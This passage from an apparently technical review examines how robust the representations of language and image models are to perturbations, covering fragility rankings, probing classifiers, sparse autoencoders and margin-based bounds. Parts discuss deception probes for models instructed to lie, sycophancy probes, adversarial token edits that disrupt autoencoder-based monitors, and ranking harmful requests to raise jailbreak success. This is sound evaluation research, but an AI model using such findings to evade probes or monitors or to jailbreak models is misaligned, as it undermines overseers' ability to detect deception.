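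The larger models may be stable under most synonym substitutions, regardless of which model the search used. A matched control that substitutes random synonyms at the same positions would distinguish shared invariance from this general stability. It would also identify a model that gets a perfect Hard-SCoPE by giving every text the same answer. For base models, the assessor can replace the class probabilities with sentence vectors and use the normalized shift. The method is most useful for checking whether a new checkpoint is still invariant to the same substitutions as an older, well-tested one.

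### Ranking individual texts with SALMAN

An average shift does not show which texts are fragile. SALMAN, the method of Cheng and colleagues, ranks them without perturbing any. It compares the distances between texts near the model's input with those near its output:

1. Run every text through the frozen model and pool one vector from the first layer and one from the last.
2. Build one graph from the first-layer vectors and another from the last-layer vectors. In each, link every text to its nearest neighbours, then prune links that add little to the overall structure.
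3. Measure the distance between two texts in each graph by effective resistance, as if every link were an electrical resistor. If each link has a resistance of 1, two texts joined by a single two-link path are at distance 2, and a second such path reduces the distance to 1.
4. For texts $p$ and $q$, divide the output distance by the input distance to get $\gamma(p,q)$.
5. Give each text $p$ the average of $\gamma^3 + \gamma^{-3}$ over its neighbours.

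A pair contributes 2 to the average if its distance stays the same, 8.1 if the distance doubles or halves, and 27 if it triples, so a single distorted pair can dominate a text's score. Texts with high scores are considered fragile.

To test the ranking, Cheng and colleagues took the 1% of texts with the lowest scores and the 1% with the highest. They deleted, inserted or swapped parts of these texts, then measured the cosine between the vectors of the original and edited versions. SST-2 contains extracts from film reviews, and MNLI contains pairs of sentences for judging whether one implies the other.

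| Model and texts | Cosine, lowest scores | Cosine, highest scores | Ratio of the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.9911 | 0.8711 | 14 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 0.9990 | 0.9153 | 85 |
| Llama 2 7B, SST-2 | 0.9867 | 0.9160 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B, MNLI | 0.9925 | 0.9842 | 2 |

Cheng and colleagues do not report the average cosine between unrelated texts, so the cosines do not show whether any of these shifts is large. The last column avoids this problem because it compares two groups from the same model, so the missing average would cancel out. SALMAN clearly finds texts whose representations shift more, though its advantage varies widely.

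SALMAN also did better than two simpler rankings on GPT-2 when a program replaced words with synonyms. On SST-2, the cosines of SALMAN's two groups differed by 0.021. A ranking by the size of the vectors gave a difference of 0.003 in the wrong direction, since the texts it ranked as fragile moved less than the others. A ranking by the Jacobian, which describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, gave a difference of 0.0001.

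These tests cover only the extremes, so they provide little evidence about the order of the other 98%. The number of neighbours in the graph ranges from 10 to 70 and differs between perturbation methods, even for the same model and texts. The score uses no perturbation, so this setting should not need to depend on the perturbation used in the test, and choosing it after seeing the results would exaggerate the gap. In the one check of this setting, the ranking separated the groups when the graph used 15, 20 or 30 neighbours. Text length could also explain the gap. Cheng and colleagues matched the groups by the number of edits, but the same number of edits changes a larger share of a short text, so a ranking by length alone would be a useful baseline.

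The ranking may also depend more on the texts than on the model. Cheng and colleagues used it to choose harmful requests for jailbreaks, prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards. Attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 56% of the time on requests ranked with its own vectors and 48% on requests ranked with GPT-2's. These figures come from about five requests, the top 1% of 520, but they suggest that both models share much of the fragility. SALMAN is therefore better for choosing texts to test than for comparing checkpoints.

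The SALMAN score also counts every distortion against the model, including useful ones. Two sentences that differ only in whether they use *suspect* or *doubt* can have similar representations near the input, and a good model should move them apart. It should also bring together paraphrases that use different words. Both changes raise the score, so someone must read the highest-ranked texts to find out whether the model is unstable there or has distinguished meanings correctly.

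### Does training for stability preserve meaning?

The same problem arises when developers train representations to be stable. The small network in CDAE, the method of Heydari and colleagues, compresses BERT's sentence vector from 768 numbers to 128. One part of the training compares each clean sentence with the perturbed versions of all 512 sentences in a batch. If $z_i$ is the clean vector of sentence $i$ and $z'_j$ the perturbed vector of sentence $j$, the loss in this direction is

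$$-\ln \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z'_i)/0.07)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z_i, z'_j)/0.07)}$$

The loss is small when a sentence is much closer to its own perturbed version than to the others. The retrieval test that Heydari and colleagues use for evaluation is nearly the same task, so high retrieval scores show that the training worked but are weak evidence that the vectors preserve meaning.

The training pairs give a reason to doubt it. In each one, a program has altered 70% of the content words by deleting them, masking them or replacing them with synonyms. Deleting two words from "A man plays a guitar" can leave "A plays a", and the network learns to give both texts similar vectors. Content words include adverbs, and standard taggers label *not* as an adverb, so unless the program makes an exception, some pairs teach the network to give a sentence and its negation similar vectors. The loss pushes apart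 only different sentences in the same batch, most of which are about different things anyway.

A second part of the training works against this loss of detail. Another network must reconstruct BERT's clean vector from the 128 numbers, which it could not do if they reflected only the subject of the sentence. But a distinction that barely changes BERT's vector can still be lost, because omitting it adds little to the reconstruction error.

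The results are inconclusive because CDAE's advantage over plain BERT became large only under heavy edits. When up to about 30% of content words were replaced by synonyms, BERT already retrieved almost every original sentence. At 90%, CDAE retrieved about 90% of the originals, compared with 46% for BERT. But a sentence with that many content words replaced by random synonyms may well mean something else, so it is not obvious that its vector should stay close to the original's.

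Heydari and colleagues did not test performance on downstream tasks. Their dataset, SNLI, has labels that mark whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They discarded these labels, but an assessor could use them for a first check of whether CDAE preserves meaning, by computing the normalized shift for both kinds of pair with plain BERT and with CDAE. If CDAE reduces the shift as much for contradictions as for implications, it has gained stability by losing differences in meaning. Small edits that reverse the meaning, such as adding *not*, would make a stricter test, since contradictory sentences in SNLI often differ in many words.

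### When later layers correct the shift

A shift in an early layer can shrink before it reaches the output. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine shift of pooled vectors across the layers of five models, of which only Gemma-2-9B was a base model. The perturbations included typos, scanning errors and changed capitalization. In Gemma and Phi-3.5, the shift started large, but 21 to 60% of it disappeared by the last layer. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew, and almost none of the initial shift disappeared except with homophones.

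Labiosa and colleagues compared these curves across mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning questions in two models and found that their shape hardly changed. A profile measured on one kind of text may therefore hold for others.

The shift between clean and perturbed text can shrink in later layers even if those layers corrected nothing, because the representations of all texts may have moved closer together. Suppose the shift falls from 0.10 to 0.05 while the average distance between unrelated texts falls from 0.20 to 0.06. The shift has then risen from 50% to 83% of that average distance, so the perturbed text is relatively further from its clean version. The assessor should therefore normalize the shift at every layer before concluding that a model recovers.

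Normalization might also explain why character errors shifted Llama 3's representations more than Phi-3.5's but harmed its accuracy less. Under three kinds of character error, the last-layer shift was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama 3 and 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5. Llama 3 still solved 87 to 90% of the mathematics problems it had solved in clean form, compared with 60 to 72% for Phi-3.5. Labiosa and colleagues conclude that the size of the shift and the error rate are different things. They may be right, but the raw shifts are not comparable between models. As a made-up example, if unrelated texts were on average 0.30 apart in Llama 3 and 0.04 apart in Phi-3.5, a shift of 0.082 in Llama 3 would be 27% of the average distance for that model, and a shift of 0.020 in Phi-3.5 would be 50%. The real averages would be easy to measure.

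This issue does not arise within a single model, but even there the size of the shift was a weak guide to failure. In roughly the first half of Phi-3.5's layers, the problems that the model got wrong because of the perturbation had no larger shifts than the others. In the last few layers their shifts were larger, and the difference reached about half a standard deviation for most perturbations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen failure has a larger shift than a randomly chosen success only about 64% of the time.

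Labiosa and colleagues also replaced the perturbed activations at one layer with the clean ones and counted how many failed problems the model then solved. In Phi-3.5 and Llama 3, the two models where they consider the procedure reliable, early layers gave the most recoveries, and layers with larger shifts tended to give fewer (correlations of −0.72 to −0.88). Neighbouring layers are so alike that each correlation amounts to only three to five independent observations, but the direction is clear enough to rule out using the largest shift to locate the cause of a failure.

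Whether a remaining shift matters depends on how the application uses the vector. If a perturbation moves the representation by $\delta$, the scores from a linear head $W$ change by $W\delta$. This product can be zero even when the shift is large, and a small shift in the wrong direction can reverse the answer. If later layers correct an early shift, it does little harm to a head on the last layer, but it still matters to a developer who takes sentence vectors from the middle of the model.

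## Probing classifiers on perturbed text

A probe can show whether a shift in a representation affects a particular property, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe has the same form as the head $W$ that a developer would add to a frozen model, so its errors on perturbed text resemble those of a simple application.

### The protocol

Suppose the assessor has a few thousand short statements like "Paris is the capital of France", half of them true and half false.

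1. Split the statements into training and test sets, then perturb every statement. Each perturbed version stays in the same set as its original.
2. Run all the texts through the frozen model and record one vector per text at a fixed layer.
3. Train a probe on the clean training vectors, and test it on the clean and the perturbed test vectors.
4. Train a second probe of the same kind, with the same number of examples, on the perturbed training vectors. Test it on the perturbed test vectors.

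Suppose the first probe is right on 90% of the clean statements and 70% of the perturbed ones, and the second, retrained probe is right on 86% of the perturbed ones. Retraining recovered 16 of the 20 points the first probe lost, so that part of the loss came from a change in the boundary that separates true from false statements in the vectors. The information behind the other 4 points may be gone, or finding it may take a more flexible probe, more examples or another layer.

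The 4-point loss may also be partly noise. With 500 test statements, it could arise if the second probe got 40 edited statements wrong that the first got right in clean form, and got 20 right that the first got wrong. The paired 95% interval for the loss would then run from about 1 to 7 points.

Many studies report AUC (also written AUROC) instead of accuracy. For a truth probe, this is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair incorrectly. AUC is useful alongside accuracy because it doesn't depend on the cut-off between "true" and "false". If a perturbation adds the same amount to every score, the probe's accuracy can fall to 50% while its AUC stays the same. Moving the cut-off then restores the accuracy without retraining.

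An application usually receives a mix of clean and damaged text and can't switch between two classifiers. A third probe, trained on both kinds of text, tests whether a single decision boundary works for both.

### What the probe learned by itself

A high score does not prove that pre-training put the property into the representation, because the probe is also trained. If *Paris* occurs mostly in true statements and *Atlantis* in false ones, a probe can score well just by recognizing those words.

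One control is to repeat the protocol on a copy of the model with random weights. The copy has learned nothing about language, but it still tends to give the same word similar vectors, which a probe can memorize. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, point to earlier studies in which random representations did as well as trained ones or better, and attribute this to overfitting. Suppose that in the example, probes on the random copy score 75% on clean text and, after retraining, 74% on perturbed text. Pre-training then adds 15 points on clean text and 12 on perturbed text. Its contribution has shrunk by a fifth, which the fall from 90% to 86% doesn't show.

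In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed another control, called the control task. It gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 30 points, while a larger probe with 92% and 85% has a selectivity of only 7. The larger probe's extra accuracy on the real task probably comes from memorizing. For properties of whole sentences, the arbitrary label can depend on the subject noun, as long as the same nouns recur in the test set.

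Selectivity can rise on perturbed text even when the probe does worse on both the real and control tasks. Typos break words into unfamiliar tokens, which makes memorizing harder. If control accuracy falls from 60% to 50% while real accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, selectivity rises from 30 to 36 points. A report should therefore give both accuracies.

Accuracy after full training also hides how much data the probe needed. Voita and Titov's description length, from 2020, measures this by treating the labels as a message. The sender and the receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels, and sends them in portions. After each portion, the receiver trains a probe on everything received so far and uses it to predict the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions make the message short. With $K$ possible labels and $t_1$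 labels in the first portion, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i} \log_2 p_i(\text{portion } i+1)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $i$ portions. Here is an invented example with 800 true-or-false labels:

| Labels sent | Labels already used for training | Bits per label, clean | Bits, clean | Bits per label, perturbed | Bits, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
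| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.3 | 120 |
| Total | | | 360 | | 450 |

With 400 training labels, the two probes predicted equally well. But the perturbed labels required 25% more bits in total, because the probe needed more examples to reach the same quality. How easily a probe learns a feature is called extractability, which has been proposed as a predictor of which features a model will rely on after fine-tuning.

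Immer and colleagues favour a Bayesian score that also penalizes needless complexity. The score is the probability of the observed labels, averaged over all the probes that a prior allows. Across 28 tasks, random representations never beat pre-trained ones on this score. The best kind of probe varied with the task and the representation, so using a single fixed design can put one checkpoint at a disadvantage. It is fairer to use validation results to choose a probe from the same set for each checkpoint, on clean and on perturbed text.

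Probes also vary by chance, since each starts from random weights and is trained on examples in random order. Training five or ten with different seeds shows how large this variation is.

The last control is to test the probe on topics and words absent from its training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested deception probes on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models. One probe for the 27-billion-parameter model was trained on factual questions that the model had answered, on instruction, either honestly or falsely. Its AUC was 1.00 on new questions of that kind but 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own estimated beliefs. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the probe still distinguished the two groups but mostly ranked them in the wrong order.

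### A fragile probe or a fragile model

Negation shows why the second probe matters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes training probes on affirmative statements about six topics and testing them on negated statements about the same facts, so that only the syntax changes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the success of this transfer depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, so they classified true statements as false and vice versa. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well. Choosing the earliest layer with a high score on unnegated statements would therefore have meant choosing one where the probe fails completely on negated ones.

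An AUC near 0 means the information is present, since reversing the probe's predictions would make it nearly perfect. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also found the information by retraining. When they trained and tested their probes on negated statements, the AUC was about as high as on the originals. They conclude that earlier failures on negation came from the trained probe, not the underlying representations.

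Other edits did reduce the AUC of retrained probes. Haller and colleagues trained a linear and a non-linear probe for each of ten models, only one of them a base model (OLMo 7B), on four datasets of true and false statements or answers. The edits included one to five typos, extra punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, unusual word order, and machine translation into French and Spanish. They also asked the models directly, with six solved examples in the prompt, and compared the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect".

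All three methods began with an AUC of at least 0.96 on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 Instruct and a set of simple facts. AUC fell as the edits raised the text's average perplexity. Haller and colleagues fitted a line to AUC against perplexity, and its slope was −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes and −0.64 for the direct question. The model's answers therefore deteriorated faster than its representations, which is consistent with a prompting test having extra ways to fail. Translation was an exception, because it reduced AUC sharply but hardly changed perplexity.

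The slopes are less useful for comparing models. On the same facts, the slope was −1.53 for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and −0.07 for the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3, and Haller and colleagues call the Llama model the least robust. They describe the slopes as standardized, but a slope between two standardized variables equals their correlation and cannot go below −1. If the slopes still depend on the scale of perplexity, a model that predicts text better can look less robust. For example, if AUC falls by 0.2 in two models while perplexity rises by 40 in one and 20 in the other, the second slope is twice as steep for the same drop in AUC. Comparing the two models' AUCs under the same edit avoids this problem.

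The falling AUC supports the claim that these probes, at these layers, were worse at separating true from false statements. Haller and colleagues go further and interpret it as evidence that the models' knowledge is itself brittle. They chose the layer on clean text, so some of the loss may be recoverable at another layer. A typo can also change a name or a number, and so change whether the statement is true. However, scores might be lower on unseen topics, because the training and test sets were random samples from the same topics and topic-specific words may have helped the probes.

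### Paraphrases and changes of style

The results for paraphrases range from near-total failure to a small loss. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a linear direction that separated honest from dishonest responses on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The models, which included Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 1.4B, had been fine-tuned on false answers, so they were no longer base models. The AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions. With paraphrasing, it was between 0.52 and 0.59 on 106 held-out questions, whether the paraphrase replaced words, changed the sentence structure or came from translating the text into another language and back.

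With so few questions, most of those values are not clearly different from chance. They show that the fixed direction used in the test is fragile, but not that the models are, since a retrained probe might have found the information elsewhere. Some of the drop from the near-perfect clean score may also come from new questions rather than new wording, if the models had seen the clean questions during fine-tuning. The right baseline is the AUC on the original wording of the same 106 questions.

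By contrast, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.926, only about 7% below the clean result, for correctness probes trained on original answers and tested on paraphrased answers to unseen questions. But the paraphrases were very mild. The five forms of each answer were the original and four versions that put a stock phrase such as "Simply put" in front of it. Because the words of the answer never changed, this test rules out a dependence on how the answer opens but gives little evidence about robustness to synonyms or new sentence structures.

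Kumar changed the style of the model's responses much more. He used honest and dishonest answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, academic prose and sarcasm, with 200 honest and 200 dishonest answers per style. Kumar trained a probe on plain answers and tested it on all eight styles. For two sizes of model, Kumar then trained a second probe on plain answers plus four of the styles, and tested it on the other four. The table gives the average AUC on those four unseen styles.

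| Gemma 3 model | Plain training, first experiment | Plain training, second experiment | Training with four styles, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| 27 billion weights | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery from 0.485 to 0.983 seems to have come from changing the layer rather than from the varied training. The first experiment used layer 27 of the larger model, and the second used layer 34, where the plain probe already scored 0.921. Varied training added only about 0.06 to that. Something else may also have changed between the experiments, because the plain probe improved on the smaller model too, and Kumar does not mention a new layer for that model.

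The choice of layer affects one of Kumar's main conclusions, that narrow training data made the larger model's probe far more fragile than the smaller model's in the first experiment. Kumar concludes this because varied training removed the difference, but in the second experiment the difference was already absent with plain training. The layer explains the results at least as well. An assessor should therefore test several layers on perturbed validation text before concluding that one checkpoint is more robust than another, and compare two training methods only at the same layer.

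The probe also probably does not detect deception. In 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer. The probe scored these as highly as the successful lies, with an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000 for both. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the model's state under a deceptive instruction, not whether the answer is deceptive. Stability under a change of style cannot settle this, because even a perfectly stable probe can detect the wrong property.

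Results on chat models also don't automatically carry over to base models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred substantially better in base models than in chat models between ordinary truth and sycophantic lying (false statements that please the user). Even in a chat model, Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on all the kinds of statement together worked on every dataset. As in the protocol above, failure to transfer between two kinds of text doesn't rule out a single boundary that works for both.

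### When a sparse autoencoder changes more than the model

A sparse autoencoder is a more elaborate way to read a representation. It is a separate network, trained without labels, that rewrites the model's vector as a combination of a few active features, called latents, out of many thousands. Researchers then describe what each latent seems to respond to, such as sport or legal language. If the latents change when the text is edited, either the model's vector has changed in an important way or the autoencoder has exaggerated a small change.

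Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured concept overlap in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. Concept overlap is the share of the most active latents that a text and its edited version have in common. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and the autoencoder. But the few individual latents that Li and colleagues had selected for closer study did not switch between active and inactive. So a monitor that uses one strong latent may be steadier than one that uses all of the most active latents.

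Adversarial edits did much more damage. A search that could replace or add a single token reduced the overlap with the original to roughly 20 to 30% in the main population-level test. To test whether the model's own vectors had changed as much, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on them for four broad concepts, such as whether a news headline was about business. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 attacked texts per probe, their miss rate for the concept rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The attacks had therefore changed the readout but left the information about the concept largely intact in the underlying activations.

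The comparison is not quite even, however. The probes looked for one broad subject, which a single foreign token seldom hides, while the overlap counts every active latent, including any that respond to particular words. Some latents should change when a synonym is substituted, because the text contains a different word. The overlap also treats each latent as either active or inactive, so a small change near the cut-off counts as much as a large one. Training the same four probes on the latents would allow a direct comparison. If those probes also stayed accurate on perturbed text, the autoencoder would have preserved the broad concepts too, and the low overlap would mostly reflect changes in detail.

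A fall in concept overlap therefore gives an assessor of a base model a reason to examine the representation more closely, but it does not measure the representation's robustness. To tell whether the model or the autoencoder caused the fall, the assessor needs both the normalized shift of the original vectors and a retrained probe.

### Information that the model uses

A successful probe shows that a property can be read from a vector, but the model may not use that property. If it doesn't, damage to that information will not affect the model's predictions. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers change it inside the representation, run the rest of the model, and see whether the predictions change.

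Elazar and colleagues, who also built ParaRel, did this by removal and called it amnesic probing. They train a linear probe, whose weights form a vector $w$, and delete the part of the representation $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$, from which this probe can no longer detect the property. The researchers repeat the step with new probes until no linear probe does better than chance, then return the edited vector to the model. If the model's word predictions stay the same, the model was probably not using the property. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) report in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* that the method showed BERT relies to varying degrees on parts of speech, grammatical relations and types of name. After removal in an early layer, however, later layers could often restore the property,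 probably because BERT had also encoded it non-linearly.

Davies and colleagues therefore allow any probe that has a gradient, and change the property instead of deleting it. If $g$ is the probe, $z'$ the value that they want it to find and $\mathcal{L}$ the probe's loss, one step in the direction that lowers the loss is

$$h' = h - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_h \mathcal{L}(g(h), z')\big)$$

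Here $\epsilon$ limits how far each number in the vector can move. They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on 14 kinds of cloze query. Each kind depends on one relation between words, such as "is a" in "A laser is a ... which creates coherent light." They edited only the final vector at the blank, from which the model predicts the missing word directly, so no later layer could undo the change. They repeated the experiment with ten differently initialized probes.

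The model's predictions should change when the edit targets the relation the query depends on, and stay the same when it targets one of the other 13. The competence score is the average agreement with this pattern over all 14 edits. BERT scored 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334, although both answered about 31% of the queries correctly. Davies and colleagues expect models with higher scores to be more robust to new phrasings, but they did not test this by perturbing the queries.

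Like many invariance measures, the score rewards a model for ignoring every edit. A model whose predictions never change would score 13/14, or 0.93, because 13 of the 14 edits are supposed to have no effect. Davies and colleagues instead compare the models with one whose predictions change after every edit, which would score 1/14, or 0.07. BERT's 0.381 also implies that, on average, only 33 to 41% of its top predictions stayed the same after edits to the 13 irrelevant relations. Either BERT depends heavily on those relations, or the edits damaged other information. Reporting results for relevant and irrelevant edits separately would avoid the first problem, but deciding between the two explanations requires a control.

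Davies and colleagues warn about this collateral damage and report results for $\epsilon = 0.1$ because larger values caused too much of it. At 0.3, even random perturbations did considerable damage, so a changed prediction no longer showed that the model had used the property. This is because a small change to every number can move the whole vector far. If all 768 numbers in a BERT vector change by 0.1, the vector moves a distance of 2.8, and if they change by 0.3, it moves 8.3. But smaller steps may not change the property enough to affect any prediction. According to Davies and colleagues, later work by Canby and colleagues found this trade-off in every method of this kind that they tested.

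The natural control is a random edit of the same size to the same vectors. If an edit along the probe's gradient changes 60% of the predictions and a random one changes 55%, the property explains very little of the effect. If the random edit changes 5%, the model probably uses what the probe found. Running both edits on clean and perturbed text shows whether the model still uses the property after the text is perturbed, which a retrained probe cannot show.

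## Scores that bound or forecast the robustness of a linear classifier

Whether an edit changes the answer of a linear classifier on a frozen model depends on how far the edit moves the representation and how far the representation was from the classifier's decision boundary. An assessor can measure the first distance before any classifier exists. Nern and colleagues proved two inequalities that connect this measurement to the robustness of any linear classifier that a developer later trains on the model, and tested them on image models.

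### The adversarial sensitivity score and the loss

The adversarial sensitivity (AS) score is the largest distance that an allowed perturbation can move the representation, averaged over $n$ inputs:

$$\mathrm{AS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\;\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

Here $\delta$ is a change added to the input $x_i$, and $\epsilon$ limits its size, for example by capping the change in each pixel of an image. If the largest possible shifts for three images are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6, the AS score is 1.0. The calculation needs no labels.

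The first theorem limits how much such perturbations can raise the loss of a classifier $f(x) = Wg(x)$. With probability at least $1-\rho$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; C_1\, L(W)\cdot \mathrm{AS} \;+\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

The left side is the average loss under the worst allowed perturbation minus the average loss on clean inputs. $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change when the classifier's scores change, and $L(W)$ measures the size of the head's weights. For cross-entropy, $C_1$ is 2 and $L(W)$ is the length of the longest row of $W$. If the representation moves by a vector $v$, the score of class $i$ changes by $W_i \cdot v$, which is at most $\|W_i\|\,\|v\|$. Cross-entropy changes by at most twice the largest change in any score, and averaging over the inputs gives the first term.

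The second term accounts for the limited sample size. If $C_2$, the highest value the loss can take, is 10 and $\rho$ is 5%, this term is 0.78 for 300 inputs and 0.14 for 10,000. The inputs must be independent draws from the population of interest, and the developer must not have trained $W$ on them.

The bound is loose. For one image model and task, the AS score was 0.98 and $L(W)$ was 4.4, so the first term is $2 \times 4.4 \times 0.98 = 8.6$, but the loss rose by only 0.74. The task had ten classes, and a classifier that gives each class the same probability has a loss of 2.3, so a guarantee that the loss will rise by no more than 8.6 excludes very little. In the six combinations of model and task that Nern and colleagues tested, the bound was 12 to 55 times the actual increase.

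The theorem is more useful for showing what a developer can change. The AS score is a property of the frozen model, but $L(W)$ depends on how the developer trains the head. When Nern and colleagues kept the same representation and added a penalty on large weights, $L(W)$ fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the increase in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46.

The theorem also shows why the AS score alone can't rank two checkpoints. Multiplying $g(x)$ by a constant and dividing $W$ by the same constant changes the score but not the product $L(W)\cdot\mathrm{AS}$.

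### When a prediction cannot flip

The second theorem concerns a single input. Suppose the classifier gives class $y$ the highest score for $x$. No allowed perturbation can change that prediction if the largest shift of the representation is smaller than the normalized margin, which is the smallest value that the ratio on the right takes for any rival class $j$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;<\; \frac{\text{gap}_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2} \quad \text{for every rival } j$$

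The numerator on the right is the gap between the scores, or logits, of class $y$ and a rival class $j$. The denominator is the length of the difference between their rows in $W$.

The proof takes three lines. Let $v = g(x+\delta)-g(x)$. After the perturbation, the gap between $y$ and $j$ is

$$\begin{aligned}
f(x+\delta)_y - f(x+\delta)_j &= (W_y-W_j)\cdot g(x) + (W_y-W_j)\cdot v\\
&= f(x)_y-f(x)_j + (W_y-W_j)\cdot v\\
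&\ge f(x)_y-f(x)_j - \|W_y-W_j\|_2\,\|v\|_2
\end{aligned}$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the absolute value of two vectors' inner product is at most the product of their lengths. The new gap is positive whenever $\|v\|_2$ is smaller than the old gap divided by $\|W_y-W_j\|_2$. If this holds for every rival class, $y$ still has the highest score. Many heads also add a constant to each class's score, but the perturbation doesn't change these constants, so the proof still works.

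For example, a film-review classifier that gives "favourable" a score of 2 and "unfavourable" a score of −1 has a logit gap of 3. If the difference between the two rows of weights has a length of 2, the margin is 1.5. A shift of at most 0.98 cannot change the prediction, because it reduces the gap by at most 1.96.

If the largest shift is 2.11, its size alone does not determine whether the prediction will flip. The shift could reduce the gap by up to 4.22, but it flips the answer only if it points within about 45 degrees of the most harmful direction. In a space of 768 dimensions, a shift of that length in a random direction typically moves the vector only about 0.08 towards or away from the boundary. Random damage would therefore almost never flip this prediction, but a shift found by searching for harmful directions might.

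The theorem requires the largest shift for each input, but the AS score is an average. A model with an AS score of 0.98 may still have many inputs whose largest shift exceeds 1.5.

The guarantee also depends on the true maximum shift, and a search gives only a lower bound on it. Suppose an input has a margin of 1.5, and a search reports a largest shift of 1.4 but misses a perturbation that moves the representation by 1.6. The condition then seems to hold when it doesn't. A guarantee requires a certified upper bound, which is a distance that has been proven to be at least as large as the shift from any allowed perturbation. Nern and colleagues note that certification methods have been difficult to scale to large image datasets, and they used a search in their own tests.

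### What the tests on image models found

Nern and colleagues used two image models pre-trained on adversarial examples. One was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and the other on ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 categories. The new tasks were CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (six kinds of scenery).

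They used projected gradient descent to find large shifts. This method repeatedly moves the image a small step in a harmful direction and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed range. They attacked the finished classifiers with a separate search of the same kind. The table gives the AS score before transfer, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen model, the share of images that met the condition in the second theorem, and the accuracy under attack after full fine-tuning.

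| Image model | New task | AS score | Linear, clean | Linear, attacked | Condition met | Fully fine-tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0% | 56.2% | 10.1% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4% | 15.8% | 0.1% | 38.4% |
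| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2% | 0% | 0% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% | 85.8% |

The attack did not change the model's prediction for any image that met the condition. The theorem guarantees this when the shifts are true maxima, so the result is mainly evidence that the search for large shifts was good enough. The condition also misses many robust images. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 model, 42.2% of the images survived the attack but only 13.4% met the condition. The share of images that meet the condition is not very stable either. For Fashion-MNIST, it was 10.1% in one analysis and 4.6% in another with the same attack strength and accuracies.

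The score can forecast large failures of robustness in linear classifiers. Nern and colleagues suggest comparing the score on the new task's unlabeled images with the score on the pre-training data. The ImageNet model scored 1.27 on its pre-training data, about 12 times its score on CIFAR-10 and about 42 times its score on Fashion-MNIST, and robustness did not transfer to either task. Its score on the pre-training data was only about twice its score on the scenery images, and robustness did transfer to that task.

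Smaller differences in AS score between tasks did not reliably predict differences in robustness. Of the three tasks for the CIFAR-100 model, CIFAR-10 had the lowest AS score but also the lowest accuracy under attack. Based on the second theorem, a possible reason is that the score measures only how far representations move, and the margins differ from task to task.

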